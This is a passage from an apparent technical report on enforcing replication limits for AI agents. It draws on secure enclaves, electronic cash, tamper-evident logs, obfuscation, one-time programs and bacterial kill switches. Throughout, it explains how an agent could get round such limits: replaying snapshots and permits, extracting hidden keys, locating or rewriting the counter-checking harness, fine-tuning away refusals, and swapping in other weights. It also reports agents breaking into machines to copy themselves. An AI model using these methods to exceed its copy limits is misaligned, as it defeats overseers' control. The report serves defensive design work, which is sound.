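Briongos and Soriente developed a less drastic defence called CloneBuster. It detects clones by how they compete for space in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that programs share. In tests, it scored up to 0.999 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and slowed applications by at most 4%. CloneBuster can also allow a fixed number of enclaves and detect any extras, which would effectively limit copies per machine. But it cannot detect copies on other machines, where a self-replicating agent is likely to put them.

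### Replaying the memory of a running enclave

The attacks described so far use old files or extra enclaves. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could also replay parts of a running enclave's memory.

One attack, Battering RAM, places a small device between the processor and main memory to redirect some of the addresses the processor uses. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, said the device cost less than 50 euros. The researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said it could make the processor accept altered or earlier versions of encrypted memory. The attack worked against both SGX and a similar system from AMD.

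The attack exploits how current processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data at the same address always encrypt to the same result until the key changes. Old encrypted data therefore decrypt normally when an attacker puts them back at that address, so a count in an enclave's memory can be replayed just as a signed permit can. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because its encryption changed with every write. Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance.

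Intel acknowledges that two related physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, can also be used to attack attestation keys. Someone who obtained such a key could make an ordinary program pass as an enclave and report any hop count they liked, much like an agent that signs its own T5. The WireTap researchers later extended their method to newer servers in an attack called TEE.fail. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remained outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) took the same position and announced no plans for a fix.

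An agent that exists only as software can't install one of these devices on a distant server. The attacks therefore matter to a replication limit mainly when the machine's owner, or someone else who can open the machine, wants the agent to exceed its limit. That risk may be small in a well-guarded data centre, but the designer can't assume so on a stranger's computer.

### Keeping the record outside the agent's reach

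The outside record that freshness requires can take several forms, which protect against different things.

| Record outside the agent | What it blocks | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge: a new random number that must appear in the signed reply | an old reply presented as new | a new reply from an agent with an old count |
| List of used permits | a second use of the same permit | use at a verifier that doesn't share the list |
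| Monotonic counter | an old saved state | clones, if the enclave checks the counter only when it starts |

If a verifier sends an agent a random number as a challenge and asks it to sign that number together with its hop count, an agent restored from a snapshot can sign the new number with its old count. The verifier should instead send the challenge to the device that holds the monotonic counter. An enclave that reads the count also needs to send a challenge, because the method Intel suggests for reading a TPM on Linux passes through ordinary software outside the enclave. An attacker who controls that software could return an earlier reading unless the reply has to include a new challenge.

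Once a verifier keeps a reliable record, it can use the signature to check that a permit is genuine and the record to limit copying. The permits may not need hop counts, because the verifier can count the total number of copies itself.

But a verifier limits only the agents that need its approval. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal registry for AI agents and lists participants outside the framework as one of its limits. Palisade's Qwen agents ran public weights on machines they had broken into, so cloud companies couldn't have stopped them by requiring permits.

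## Offline electronic cash: detecting reuse without preventing it

Two cloud companies may both accept the same copying permit if they cannot compare records when a request arrives. Designers of electronic cash faced this problem in the 1980s. A digital coin is a number signed by a bank, so its owner can copy it and spend it in two shops. A shop could check with the bank before accepting each coin, but that is expensive, and impossible for a shop without a connection.

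In *Untraceable Electronic Cash*, Chaum, Fiat and Naor (1988) proposed letting a shop accept a coin that has already been spent elsewhere and identifying the cheat later. The second payment goes through but leaves proof of who made it, so the scheme is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof. A customer who spends each coin only once stays anonymous, even to the bank.

### How a coin exposes someone who spends it twice

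The customer's software hides her account number in the coin by splitting it into pairs of shares. For each pair, it picks a random number as the first share and calculates a second share that gives the account number when combined with the first. Either share alone reveals nothing. The paper combines shares with an operation on their binary digits, but ordinary addition works too if the software keeps only the last four digits. For the account number 4417, three pairs might look like this:

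| Pair | First share | Second share | Opened at the bakery | Opened at the bookshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9026 | 5391 | 9026 | 9026 |
| 2 | 1250 | 3167 | 3167 | 1250 |
| 3 | 7703 | 6714 | 7703 | 6714 |

A coin passes through these steps:

1. The customer's software puts a hash of every share into the coin, so she can't substitute other numbers later. The bank signs the coin without seeing the shares.
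2. The shop sends a random challenge that picks one share from each pair. The customer reveals those shares, and the shop checks them against the coin.
3. The shop later sends the coin and the revealed shares to the bank, which pays the shop and keeps the record.
4. If the same coin arrives twice, the bank looks for a pair in which the two shops opened different shares and adds them together.

In the table, both shops opened the same share of pair 1, which tells the bank nothing. Pairs 2 and 3 each give 4417.

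The customer escapes only if the two challenges are identical. Each pair has a one in two chance of matching, so the chance that all 20 pairs match is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

The bank also needs to know that the hidden shares contain the customer's real account number. For a coin with 20 pairs, she submits 40 candidates, disguised by random factors that she can remove later. The bank chooses 20 at random and makes her open them. If those are correct, it signs the other 20 as the coin. A customer who faked ten of the 40 would have a 1 in 4,588 chance of getting them all past the bank. If she then spent the coin twice, its ten honest pairs would still expose her unless the two challenges agreed on all ten, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

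### Dishonest shops and false accusations

A customer could try to defeat the scheme with a shop's help. After paying at an honest shop, she gives a complete record of the payment to a dishonest one, which submits it as its own. The bank receives identical records, so it knows that one shop is lying but not which one, and it can't recover the account number. Chaum and colleagues solved this by giving every shop a fixed challenge that differs from every other shop's in many positions. To catch a coin spent twice at the same shop, either part of the challenge stays random or the shop keeps its own list of spent coins.

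In the basic scheme, the bank could also cheat by framing a customer for spending a coin twice, so its evidence would have no legal value. In a revised version, the customer hides an extra set of random numbers in each of the 40 candidates and signs hashes of these numbers. The bank sees 20 sets when it opens candidates. It can obtain a 21st only if she spends the coin twice, so presenting 21 sets proves that she did.

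Evidence about replication permits would need similar protection. A cloud company might submit a rival's record as its own, and the permit issuer might want to discredit an operator.

### What detection needs when an agent reuses a permit

Suppose two agents started from one snapshot hold the same permit for a single copy, with their operator's account number hidden in it as 20 pairs of shares. They present it to two verifiers, each of which sends its own challenge and then rents out a machine. The issuer can identify the operator once it receives both records. A serial number and the operator's name would reveal the reuse more simply, so the shares are justified only if honest operators want to hide how many agents they run.

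Either way, finding the reuse is useful only under four conditions, which electronic cash largely meets:

- **Both records reach the same place.** A shop has to send in its coins to get paid.
- **Somebody compares them.** The bank does, because it would otherwise pay for the same coin twice.
- **The identity leads to someone who can be held to account.** The bank knows its customer and can take her to court.
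- **There is time to act.** A coin spent three times costs the bank two coins, and that loss doesn't grow while the bank investigates.

Permits for copying may fail the first condition because a cloud company gets its rent whether or not it reports the permit. If each verifier independently reported half the permits it saw, the issuer would receive both records for only a quarter of the permits used twice. It would detect heavy reuse more often, since it would receive at least two records for about 99% of permits used ten times. An agent that breaks into machines instead of renting them leaves no permit records.

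The issuer is the obvious party to compare records, but it has a reason not to if it also makes the agent and profits from extra copies. An independent registry would avoid that conflict, though it would need records from cloud companies in many countries.

Holding someone accountable is harder still, because an account number may lead to a stolen identity, or to an agent that pays its own bills and has no operator with anything to lose. If copies share their parent's credentials, the evidence doesn't show which one reused the permit. Even a genuine operator may be innocent, because restoring an agent after a crash can bring back a permit it has already used. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of digital payment designs, lists a related open problem, that of honest users losing their anonymity after double-spending.

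Agents differ from coins most in how quickly reuse must be detected, because an extra copy of an agent can make more copies. In Palisade's demonstration, each hop took the Qwen agents about 54 minutes on average. Suppose an agent starts with a permit for five hops, T5, and every agent presents its permit to three verifiers instead of one. As in the earlier example of three copies per agent, this would produce 363 copies instead of the intended five, in about four and a half hours at that pace. Verifiers that compared records every night might discover the reuse only after all 363 were running. Verifiers that compared records hourly could discover it when only three copies were complete.

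### Logs that show alterations

Verifiers would have less to reconstruct if each agent kept a trustworthy log of its copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy agents to make their logs tamper-evident. But according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents use a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite.

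In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey designed a log that protects old entries even if an attacker takes over the machine. The machine starts with a secret key shared with a trusted computer. It uses this key to calculate a tag for the first entry, hashes the key to get the key for the second, and then erases the old key. An attacker who takes over at entry 50 finds only the current key and can't recover the earlier key needed to create a valid tag for an altered entry 49. The trusted computer still has the first key, so it can calculate the others and check every tag.

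Cryptographers call this property forward security. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2003) presents constructions with security proofs and applies them to access logs on machines that attackers might break into.

Forward security protects only what a machine recorded before an attacker took it over. After that, the attacker can write anything to the log. If an agent breaks into a machine and sets up its own log there, the takeover comes before the first entry, so forward security protects none of the log. The Toronto researchers avoided relying on such logs by inspecting the machines independently.

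Snapshots are a problem even on a machine that nobody has broken into, because they can preserve old keys that the design depends on erasing. A snapshot taken just after entry 20 contains the key for entry 21. Anyone who can read that snapshot can write a different history from entry 21 onwards with valid tags.

In *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, Ma and Tsudik also pointed out that an attacker can cut off the end of the log, where the evidence of a break-in is likely to be, and every remaining entry will still pass its check. The trusted computer can detect this only if it has a record of how long the log should be. Their solution combines all the tags into one running tag, which no longer matches if anyone deletes an entry. But an old snapshot contains both the shorter log and the running tag that matches it. An agent that restored a snapshot to hide its last three copies would therefore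 pass this check as well, unless someone outside had recorded the later tag or the log's length.

The sooner the designer expects a takeover, the more often the machine should update the outside record. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that a machine likely to be compromised once a minute should report at least once or twice a minute.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner built such a system for AI agents (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026). It publishes one hash for each batch of log entries on a public blockchain, so nobody can later replace the batch unnoticed. In tests with synthetic agent activity, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and divergent history, with no false alarms. It added about 48 microseconds per entry, and publishing the hashes for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 cost $2.30.

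Those results cover only actions that the recorder captured. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly do not guarantee that every action reaches the recorder. If an agent made a copy without going through the recorder, its log would omit that copy and still pass every test.

### Histories that split

When someone runs two agents from one snapshot, each can keep a valid log from that point on. *Secure Untrusted Data Repository (SUNDR)* (Li, Krohn and colleagues, 2004) deals with a similar split in a file system for people who share files on a server they don't trust.

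In the simplest version of their design, each user signs every operation together with the full history before it. The server can't forge a signature, but it can hide one user's work from another. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same history of four operations. Ann adds a fifth, the server hides it from Ben, and Ben adds a different fifth. Neither history now contains the other. If Ben ever sees a later operation by Ann, his software will find that her history omits his fifth operation. To avoid detection, the server must never show either user the other's later operations.

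*Building secure file systems out of Byzantine storage* (Mazières and Shasha, 2002) had introduced this guarantee, called fork consistency. It lets users easily find a split as soon as they communicate, though it doesn't reveal the split immediately. According to Li and colleagues, no system can guarantee more without a trusted party online.

Ann and Ben are the victims of the split and want to discover it. Two agents that have each gained an extra allowance have no such motive and may never compare histories, so an outsider would have to collect both. Schneier and Kelsey proposed spreading this evidence among electronic wallets by having each wallet record a hash of the other's log whenever two wallets deal with each other. These records later help a bank trace a wallet that someone has tampered with. Agents could also exchange hashes, but exchanging them with outside services would be safer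 than with their own copies, since a whole group of copies might be restored together.

Li and colleagues also suggest adding a trusted device that updates one file every five seconds. Users who see its latest update know that if the server has separated them, it did so within the past five seconds. This would also shorten the delay for agents, but only those that are online almost constantly. Such an agent could instead ask a verifier for approval before each copy.

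### Combining evidence with prevention

Evidence is most attractive where prior approval is impractical. It works offline and can be very cheap, as the cost of publishing log hashes shows. Schneier and Kelsey observe that many security systems detect fraud afterwards instead of directly preventing it. These systems provide evidence for a court and rely on the threat of punishment to deter others. Early warning also lets victims cancel credentials and clean up their machines. Deterrence could work well on a company that rents out agents under its own name, even if it had no effect on the agents.

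A bank can also use evidence of reuse to cancel a customer's other coins. Chaum and colleagues describe a version in which her coins are secretly related, so if she spends one twice, the bank learns enough to give shops a blacklist that identifies the rest. An issuer could cancel an operator's unused copying permits in the same way, although an offline verifier would keep accepting them until it received the list. Cancellation would not stop copies that are already running. In the example above, an issuer that acted after four and a half hours would still have to find and stop the extra copies one by one.

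This delay is a good reason to prevent reuse where possible, and some designers of central bank digital currencies take a similar view about money. Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel (2025), in *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments*, call double-spending a structural risk of offline payment and recommend secure hardware in each user's wallet. But they note that this hardware protects only the wallet it is in and cannot keep the whole system's records consistent. *PayOff* (2024), an offline payment design, adds that someone who broke into one secure device could counterfeit unlimited money undetected. *Offline Digital Euro* (2024) rejects reliance on such hardware and identifies double-spenders when their tokens reach the bank.

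Some of the designs in *Systematization of Knowledge* combine prevention with detection. Secure hardware blocks double-spending, and if someone defeats the hardware, the payment records identify that person once the payments settle online. Permits to copy an agent could work the same way, with a monotonic counter to stop ordinary reuse and shared records to reveal when a counter has been broken.

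Guiraud and colleagues also mention capping the number of offline transfers before money has to return to the central system, which closely resembles a hop count. For agents, the issuer would grant permits for only a few hops and require an agent to contact it for more. With T2 instead of T5, the agents that used every permit three times could make 12 copies, rather than 363, before any of them needed a new permit. The issuer could then compare the verifiers' records before granting it.

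## One-time programs: what obfuscation can and cannot hide

Permits and shared records depend on someone outside the agent to check them. A designer without an outside checker might instead try to build the counter into the agent's code so thoroughly that the agent cannot find or remove it. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it still works but is very hard to understand. Even if the counter were perfectly hidden, the agent could run an old copy of the obfuscated code or write new code without the counter.

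### The black-box ideal

Black-box obfuscation, the strongest form, requires that someone who holds the obfuscated program learn nothing from its code that they could not learn by choosing inputs and watching the outputs. If an agent's harness were obfuscated this way, the agent could read all of its code and still not know where the counter was.

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the full version of a paper from 2001, proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. Their proof starts with two small programs that share two secrets, the long random strings α and β:

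- Program C outputs β if its input is α, and a row of zeros for any other input.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on α. It outputs 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only try inputs would have to guess the secrets. If each is 128 bits long, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values of α, so in practice C will return only zeros and look exactly like a program Z that always returns zeros. D doesn't help, because it returns 1 only when given a program that already gives the right answer on α.

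Someone who holds the code can feed C to D, which outputs 1. If they feed it Z instead, it outputs 0 (unless β is all zeros). They learn something they could not have learned from outside, and scrambling can't prevent this, because the scrambled C and D must still behave like the originals.

Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into one program with a switch that selects between them, so the problem also arises with a single program. They needed an extra construction for programs with fixed-length inputs, because the scrambled C might be too long to feed to D. The impossibility holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time, has to hide only one bit, or may produce a program that is occasionally wrong.

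### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a universal obfuscator, but it may still be possible to protect some programs. Barak and colleagues call their example "somewhat contrived", and an ordinary harness has no part that takes the rest of the harness as input and reveals a secret about it.

Some useful programs can have black-box protection. *Obfuscation as Instruction Decorrelation* (2024) gives the example of point functions, which respond to exactly one input. A password check is a point function. An agent's maker could therefore give it an obfuscated test for an emergency shutdown password. The agent could not work out the password from the test, but it could still delete the test.

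Later work made the outlook worse for programs that handle secret keys. In *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator*, Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues (2014) considered attackers who already have some side information. They showed that if a weaker kind of obfuscation, described next, exists for all programs, then black-box protection against such attackers fails for whole families of ordinary cryptographic programs. These include many that encrypt or sign messages, and could well include a program that signs copying permits. The result means that nobody can promise black-box protection for these programs, but not that an attacker can read the key out of every one.

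### A weaker guarantee that may be achievable

Indistinguishability obfuscation provides a narrower guarantee. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can determine which one was obfuscated.

Early constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation depended on newly invented mathematical assumptions, and researchers broke several of them. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) showed how to build it from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied for other purposes. Two of these are that certain systems of linear equations become hard to solve once someone adds errors to the answers. The third concerns mathematical groups used for encryption and proofs, and the fourth concerns very simple generators of random-looking bits. If all four are true, indistinguishability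 obfuscation exists for every program that can be written as a circuit of reasonable size.

The obfuscation guarantee covers only pairs of programs that behave identically, so it does not give a designer an unremovable counter. It would hide whether a harness checks its hop count before or after packing its files, but an agent that wants more copies has no need to know that. It does not cover a harness that refuses to copy at a hop count of zero paired with one that always copies, because the two behave differently at zero.

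Barak and colleagues give a simple construction that shows how little an obfuscator may hide while still meeting the definition. The obfuscator lists all programs of the same size that do the same thing as the original and outputs the first in alphabetical order. This would take far too long in practice, but it meets the definition because equivalent programs of the same size are all turned into the same program. That program could still contain a readable line that checks the hop count.

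More encouragingly, the same paper proves that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides the difference between two programs about as well as any other obfuscator could, if the designer first pads the programs to a suitable length. So if any obfuscator can hide a particular counter, this kind can too, but the proof does not establish whether any can.

Indistinguishability obfuscation can help remove some marks. Suppose a maker adds a hidden generation number to each copy, to trace its descent, without changing what the copy does. The marked copy then behaves identically to an unmarked one of the same size, so after both are obfuscated, nobody can tell them apart or read the number. Barak and colleagues describe the obfuscator as a watermark remover. This attack does not work on a functioning hop count, because the count changes what the agent does.

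The size of obfuscated programs is another obstacle. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews an early line of work in which a formula of size *s* grew to about *s*^10.92, later reduced to *s*⁵. At *s*⁵, a formula with 1,000 operations would grow to about 10¹⁵, before counting constant factors. Some newer methods only double the program's size but add an amount that depends on its depth, its input length and the level of security, and that amount may make up most of the total.

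### Why hidden code can still run twice

Suppose all these problems disappeared, and a maker could put a hop count inside a program that nobody could read or alter. To copy itself, the agent runs the program, which produces a new sealed program with the count lowered by one. But the old program is still on the disk with its old count, so the agent can run it again, or copy the file first and run both.

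In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum made this point about software in general in *One-Time Programs*. A one-time program runs on a single input of the user's choice, reveals only the result, and then becomes useless. Software alone can't have this property, because anyone can copy it before running it. Better obfuscation doesn't help, since the user can copy the program without looking inside. Skorobogatov exploited the same weakness to restore passcode guesses he had already used on an iPhone.

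The argument also holds for a program allowed *k* runs. A limit on runs therefore has to depend on something the user can't copy along with the program.

### A memory that gives up one of two keys

Goldwasser and colleagues proposed a simple device for this purpose, called a one-time memory. It holds two keys and a bit that starts at 0. When the user asks for one of the keys, the device checks that the bit is 0, changes it to 1 and releases that key. Every later request gets an error, so the user can never obtain the other key.

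To build a one-time program from these devices, the maker converts the original program into a circuit and encrypts the circuit so that running it requires one key for each bit of the input. Each bit has two possible keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and the maker puts each pair into its own device.

For a four-bit input, the maker supplies four devices. To run the program on 0110, the user takes the 0 key from the first device, the 1 keys from the second and third, and the 0 key from the fourth. With these four keys, the user can compute the result for 0110. To run the program on 0111 as well, the user would need the 1 key from the fourth device, which will no longer release it.

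The encrypted circuit needs no protection. Anyone can read, change or copy it, but the copies work only with the keys already released, so they all return the same answer.

In this basic design, a user could look at the circuit and some of the keys before choosing the rest of the input, and the standard security proof for encrypted circuits doesn't cover that case. Goldwasser and colleagues addressed this by having each device release a random bit along with whichever key the user chose. The user needs all of these bits to unmask the result, so they must choose the whole input before seeing any of the output.

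The hardware only has to prevent anyone from resetting the single bit and keep the key that the device never touched from leaking. The design stays secure even if everything the device does touch becomes public immediately, so it is much easier to defend than a processor that handles a master key at every step.

A maker could use one-time programs to limit copying. Each program would take a 256-bit fingerprint of one new copy and return a signed permit for it. Three programs would allow three permits and require 768 devices, 256 for each program. The maker could also fix a date in the permits. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a similar use, in which Alice goes on holiday and leaves her assistant a supply of one-time programs that can sign only emails dated September 2008.

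The devices limit the number of permits, which limits the number of copies only if a new copy needs a permit to run. Because the devices are physical, an agent can send its files to a server in another country but can't send the devices, so its copies there would have no permits to give out. The result would be a fixed total of permits for the original machine rather than a hop count that passes from parent to copy.

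Making the whole agent a one-time program is unrealistic because the encrypted circuit grows with the number of steps the original program may take, and a language model takes an enormous number. The alternative is a shielded processor that runs the entire program and counts the runs, similar to Intel SGX with a monotonic counter. This design keeps the program small but needs much more complicated hardware. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that combining small programs with simple hardware would solve a central open problem in cryptography.

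Nobody seems to sell one-time memories. The blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022) says this is probably why one-time programs are not in use, and describes an attempt to build them from components already in phones and cloud services. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) avoids the special hardware by assuming that the machine has a fixed amount of memory and can leak only a limited amount of data. An agent that rents ordinary servers breaks both assumptions, since it can get more memory and send out as much data as it likes.

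Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so storing a program in one blocks the simple attack of copying the program first. In conference slides, Liu proposes building one-time memories from "isolated qubits", quantum bits that a user can handle only one at a time. The proposal still depends on a hardware restriction, and it doesn't cover a user who can operate on several qubits together. *Impossibility of Quantum Virtual Black-Box Obfuscation of Classical Circuits* (2020) shows that even an obfuscator that turns an ordinary program into a quantum state cannot achieve the black-box ideal for every program.

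### How long hidden keys last in practice

Companies that sell films or process payments on phones still need to hide keys in software, despite the theoretical limits. Their methods are called white-box cryptography because the attacker can see everything the program does. The public WhibOx contests test these methods. Designers submit the source code of a program that contains a secret key, and attackers download it and try to extract the key.

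The first contest, in 2017, used AES, the most common cipher for encrypting data. Attackers broke all 94 submissions, and only 13 lasted more than a day. The best design, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko of the University of Luxembourg, lasted 28 days, and the next two lasted 12 and 11. The same pair won again in 2019, in a contest that ran for five months (WhibOx, 2019). Researchers later published an attack that broke all three of the 2019 winning designs.

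In 2021 the organisers moved on to ECDSA, a widely used digital signature method that is closer to the problem of signing permits. Barbu, Beullens and colleagues note in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (2022) that little research had been published at the time on how to protect ECDSA in software.

The results of the fourth contest, which WhibOx (2024) reports as scores rather than survival times, suggest that even the best designs were broken. The security company IDEMIA had the top score as a designer, with 224.03, and a team mostly from Germany's federal office for information security came second, with 160.15. The attackers' table has the same top two scores, but with the German team first and IDEMIA second. Since the rules forbid teams to attack their own work, each team probably broke the other's best design. The German team broke 46 programs. The whole prize fund was $2,000, so money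 does not explain the attackers' success.

Even the best result, 28 days, would give an agent time to produce many generations of copies. The time a break takes also matters less than the number of agents that benefit from it. If all copies contain the same hidden key, one of them can extract it and send it to the others. Giving each copy a different key would prevent this, but the maker isn't there to create one when an agent copies itself, and a parent that could create its copy's key would know it.

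An agent may not even need the key, because it can replay an old permit to the program that signs new ones.

### Language models as code readers

The contest attackers were specialists, but language models are making the work easier for non-specialists. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) tested models on 36,260 obfuscated JavaScript programs. The models scored 1.72 times as high as existing tools at simplifying the code, and their versions were closer to the original programs.

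Compiled programs, which consist of instructions for the processor, are harder to read. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) first translated such programs back into rough source code and then asked models to undo the obfuscation. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, depended on the method of obfuscation:

| Method of obfuscation | Similarity to the original text, before and after | Meaning preserved, before and after |
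|---|---|---|
| Adding fake branches | 33.2% → 49.4% | 71.0% → 73.3% |
| Replacing simple instructions with complicated ones | 87.0% → 85.3% | 86.2% → 86.3% |

The model made real progress against fake branches but almost none against replaced instructions, which had left the code close to the original anyway. Much stronger models were available by the time the study appeared, so these figures probably underestimate what a current agent could do.

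They also measure a harder task than the one an agent would face. To strip a hop count, the agent only needs to find where the refusal happens. It can run the harness once with a count of 1 and once with a count of 0, and see where the two runs diverge. Good obfuscation makes this slower, for instance by repeating the check in many places, but the agent can keep trying on as many copies of the harness as it likes.

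### Writing another harness

An agent that can't decode a protected harness may still be able to replace it. The agent knows what the harness does from constantly using it, so it can write a new one that does the same job without the counter. Even perfect black-box obfuscation wouldn't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to learn anything from the old code.

Rewriting software used to be expensive enough to discourage this, but the cost has fallen sharply. In 2026, an AI-driven port of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, covered 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. A port is easier in one respect, because the original code can be read, while an agent with an obfuscated harness would have only the harness's behaviour to go by. But a basic harness is a far smaller program. It only has to send text to a model, run the commands that come back and save the results.

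Many agents wouldn't need to write their own harness, because public ones such as OpenClaw are free to download. Palisade's agents already wrote their own start-up scripts when they set up copies. A hop count in the official harness would not affect copies that run on a different one.

### Making the agent need the guarded code

Obfuscation is more useful when the guarded code supplies something the agent can't get elsewhere. For example, the maker could encrypt the agent's weights and hide the decryption key in code that also checks the hop count. Each new copy would have to pass the check before its weights could be decrypted. An agent that wrote its own harness would have a working program but no usable model. The counter lockbox in newer iPhones protects the user's data in much the same way, with a chip instead of obfuscated code.

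The arrangement has to protect against the parent as well as the copy. A running agent has already decrypted its weights, and if it can access the machine's memory or disk, it can send them to its copy unencrypted. It helps if the agent needs the secret repeatedly but never holds it. For instance, the guarded code could sign every request the agent sends to a model on a company's server, and the server could refuse unsigned requests.

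How well this works depends on how long the secret stays hidden, which the WhibOx contests measured. Most of the 2017 designs would have delayed an agent with expert skills by less than a day. Restoring an old copy of the guarded code, with its old count, would be even faster. The server could detect this if it kept its own record of copies, but then it would be acting as a verifier, and the obfuscated counter would add little.

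### Limits trained into the weights

A designer could train the model to refuse to copy itself when its count is zero, rather than rely on the harness. The refusal would be in the weights, so it would remain if someone replaced the harness, restored a snapshot, or ran several copies from that snapshot.

The weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so they can hold the rule but not the current count. The count has to be stored elsewhere, perhaps in a file or the prompt, where the agent can reset it. Training is therefore better suited to a rule that needs no count, such as never copying itself without a person's approval.

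Anyone who has the weights can also train them further, and this fine-tuning can weaken or remove a refusal. Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist fine-tuning, mainly to prevent dangerous uses of open-weight models. They describe the attacker's resources partly by the number of fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports some of the more durable results. The researchers filtered the pretraining text so that the model would not learn dangerous facts about biology. Their models appeared to withstand more hostile fine-tuning than any earlier study of this kind had tried. The researchers call this comparison rough because the earlier studies used different models, data and batch sizes. The comparison also uses the length of each study's longest attack, although some safeguards may have failed long before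 that attack ended.

This kind of durability probably wouldn't carry over to a replication limit. Teaching a model a fact it has never learned takes an attacker time. But a model that refuses to copy itself when its copy counter reaches zero can still move files and start servers, so further training only has to remove the refusal. Filtering out those skills would make the agent no good at most of the work people want from it.

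*TamperBench* (2026) offers a more consistent way to compare safeguards. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and tunes each attack to each model. This matters because a badly tuned attack can make a weak safeguard look strong. The tests also include fine-tuning with no hostile purpose. For example, an operator might fine-tune an agent on company documents and unknowingly weaken its replication limit.

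Fine-tuning a large model takes powerful processors and some skill, so a trained limit could hold back an agent that has neither. But the agent may find it easier to install a different model. According to *TamperBench*, the best open-weight models are only several months behind the best closed ones, and some of Palisade's agents already downloaded fresh weights instead of sending their own. A limit in the weights is therefore most secure when the agent's task requires a particular model that no public model is good enough to replace.

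## Kill switches in engineered bacteria: what redundant copies protect against

A designer who can't hide a counter can store several, so that the limit still works if one fails. Biologists have tested this idea on bacteria engineered to die or stop growing outside a controlled environment. Since bacteria don't plan an escape, their safeguards fail mainly through random mutations, which are errors in copying DNA. Extra safeguards work very well against such errors but add little against an agent that knows where they are.

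### Adding layers of safeguards

*Multilayered genetic safeguards limit growth of microorganisms to defined environments* (Gallagher, Patel and colleagues, 2015) describes strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that can grow only when someone supplies certain synthetic chemicals. In the simplest strains, a protein called a repressor keeps an essential gene switched off until the chemicals are present. Soil and rivers don't contain these chemicals, so a bacterium that leaks into them should stop growing.

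To measure how often this failed, the researchers spread each strain on plates with and without the chemicals and counted the colonies after 24 hours. The escape frequency is the share of cells that can form colonies without the chemicals. The US National Institutes of Health recommends a limit of one escape per 100 million cells. *Preparing synthetic biology for the world* (Moe-Behrens, Davis and Haynes, 2013) gives a typical density of 100 million cells per millilitre, so a litre of a strain exactly at the limit could contain 1,000 cells that can grow without the chemicals.

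| Safeguards | Layers | Escapes per trillion cells |
|---|---|---|
| One controlled gene | 1 | about 1,000,000 |
| Two controlled genes, same repressor | 2 | no improvement |
| One controlled gene, extra repressor | 2 | 46,000 |
| One controlled gene, extra repressor, DNA-cutting enzyme | 3 | 560 |
| Two controlled genes with different repressors, extra repressor | 3 | fewer than 500 |
| Two controlled genes with different repressors, extra repressor, DNA-cutting enzyme | 4 | fewer than 1.3 |

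The enzyme in the table cuts the cell's own DNA at 645 places. Cells of the four-layer strain make this enzyme all the time and survive only because a second enzyme shields those places. They make the second enzyme only while one of the chemicals is present.

Layering safeguards helps so much because a cell escapes only if all of them fail. If two safeguards fail independently, each in one cell per million, both fail in only one cell per trillion.

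The first strain with two controlled genes did far worse than this because both genes depended on the same repressor, so a single mutation that broke the repressor switched both of them on. The strain therefore escaped about a million times as often as one with two independent safeguards would have. The researchers fixed this by adding spare copies of the repressor's gene and using different repressors for the two genes.

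### Why longer tests find more escapes

Gallagher and colleagues also put about a billion cells of each of several strains into a litre of liquid without the chemicals and watched them for four days. About 46 of the billion two-layer cells were expected to be able to escape from the start, and a growing population of escapers appeared within a day.

The three-layer strain with two controlled genes probably had no escapers at the start, but some appeared after three days. Many of its cells had stopped dividing without dying, and the researchers suggest that these survivors gave the population time to lose its safeguards one after another. In the three-layer strain with the DNA-cutting enzyme, the number of living cells fell below detectable levels within 12 hours and stayed there. A hop count has the same weakness as the first strain, because an agent whose count reaches zero can keep running,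 and its remaining counters can fail later.

Some escapers from two different strains had the same mutation in *mutS*, a gene that helps repair copying errors. A cell with faulty repair accumulates more errors throughout its DNA, so this one mutation would make every other safeguard more likely to fail.

*Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* (Torres, Krüger and colleagues, 2016) reviews another strain, in which three essential genes needed a synthetic chemical to work. Its escape frequency was initially below 3 in 100 billion, but rose to around one in a million after a couple of days.

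In the hardest test, Gallagher and colleagues kept 790 billion cells of the four-layer strain for two weeks in a litre of liquid without the chemicals it needs, and found no survivors. That puts the escape frequency below 1.3 per trillion. Multiplying the failure rates of the separate layers gives a much lower figure, roughly one in 10¹⁹, but checking it would take more than ten million such flasks. The layers could share a rare weakness that makes the true rate thousands of times higher than the calculated one, and the test would probably have missed it.

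### The Deadman and Passcode switches

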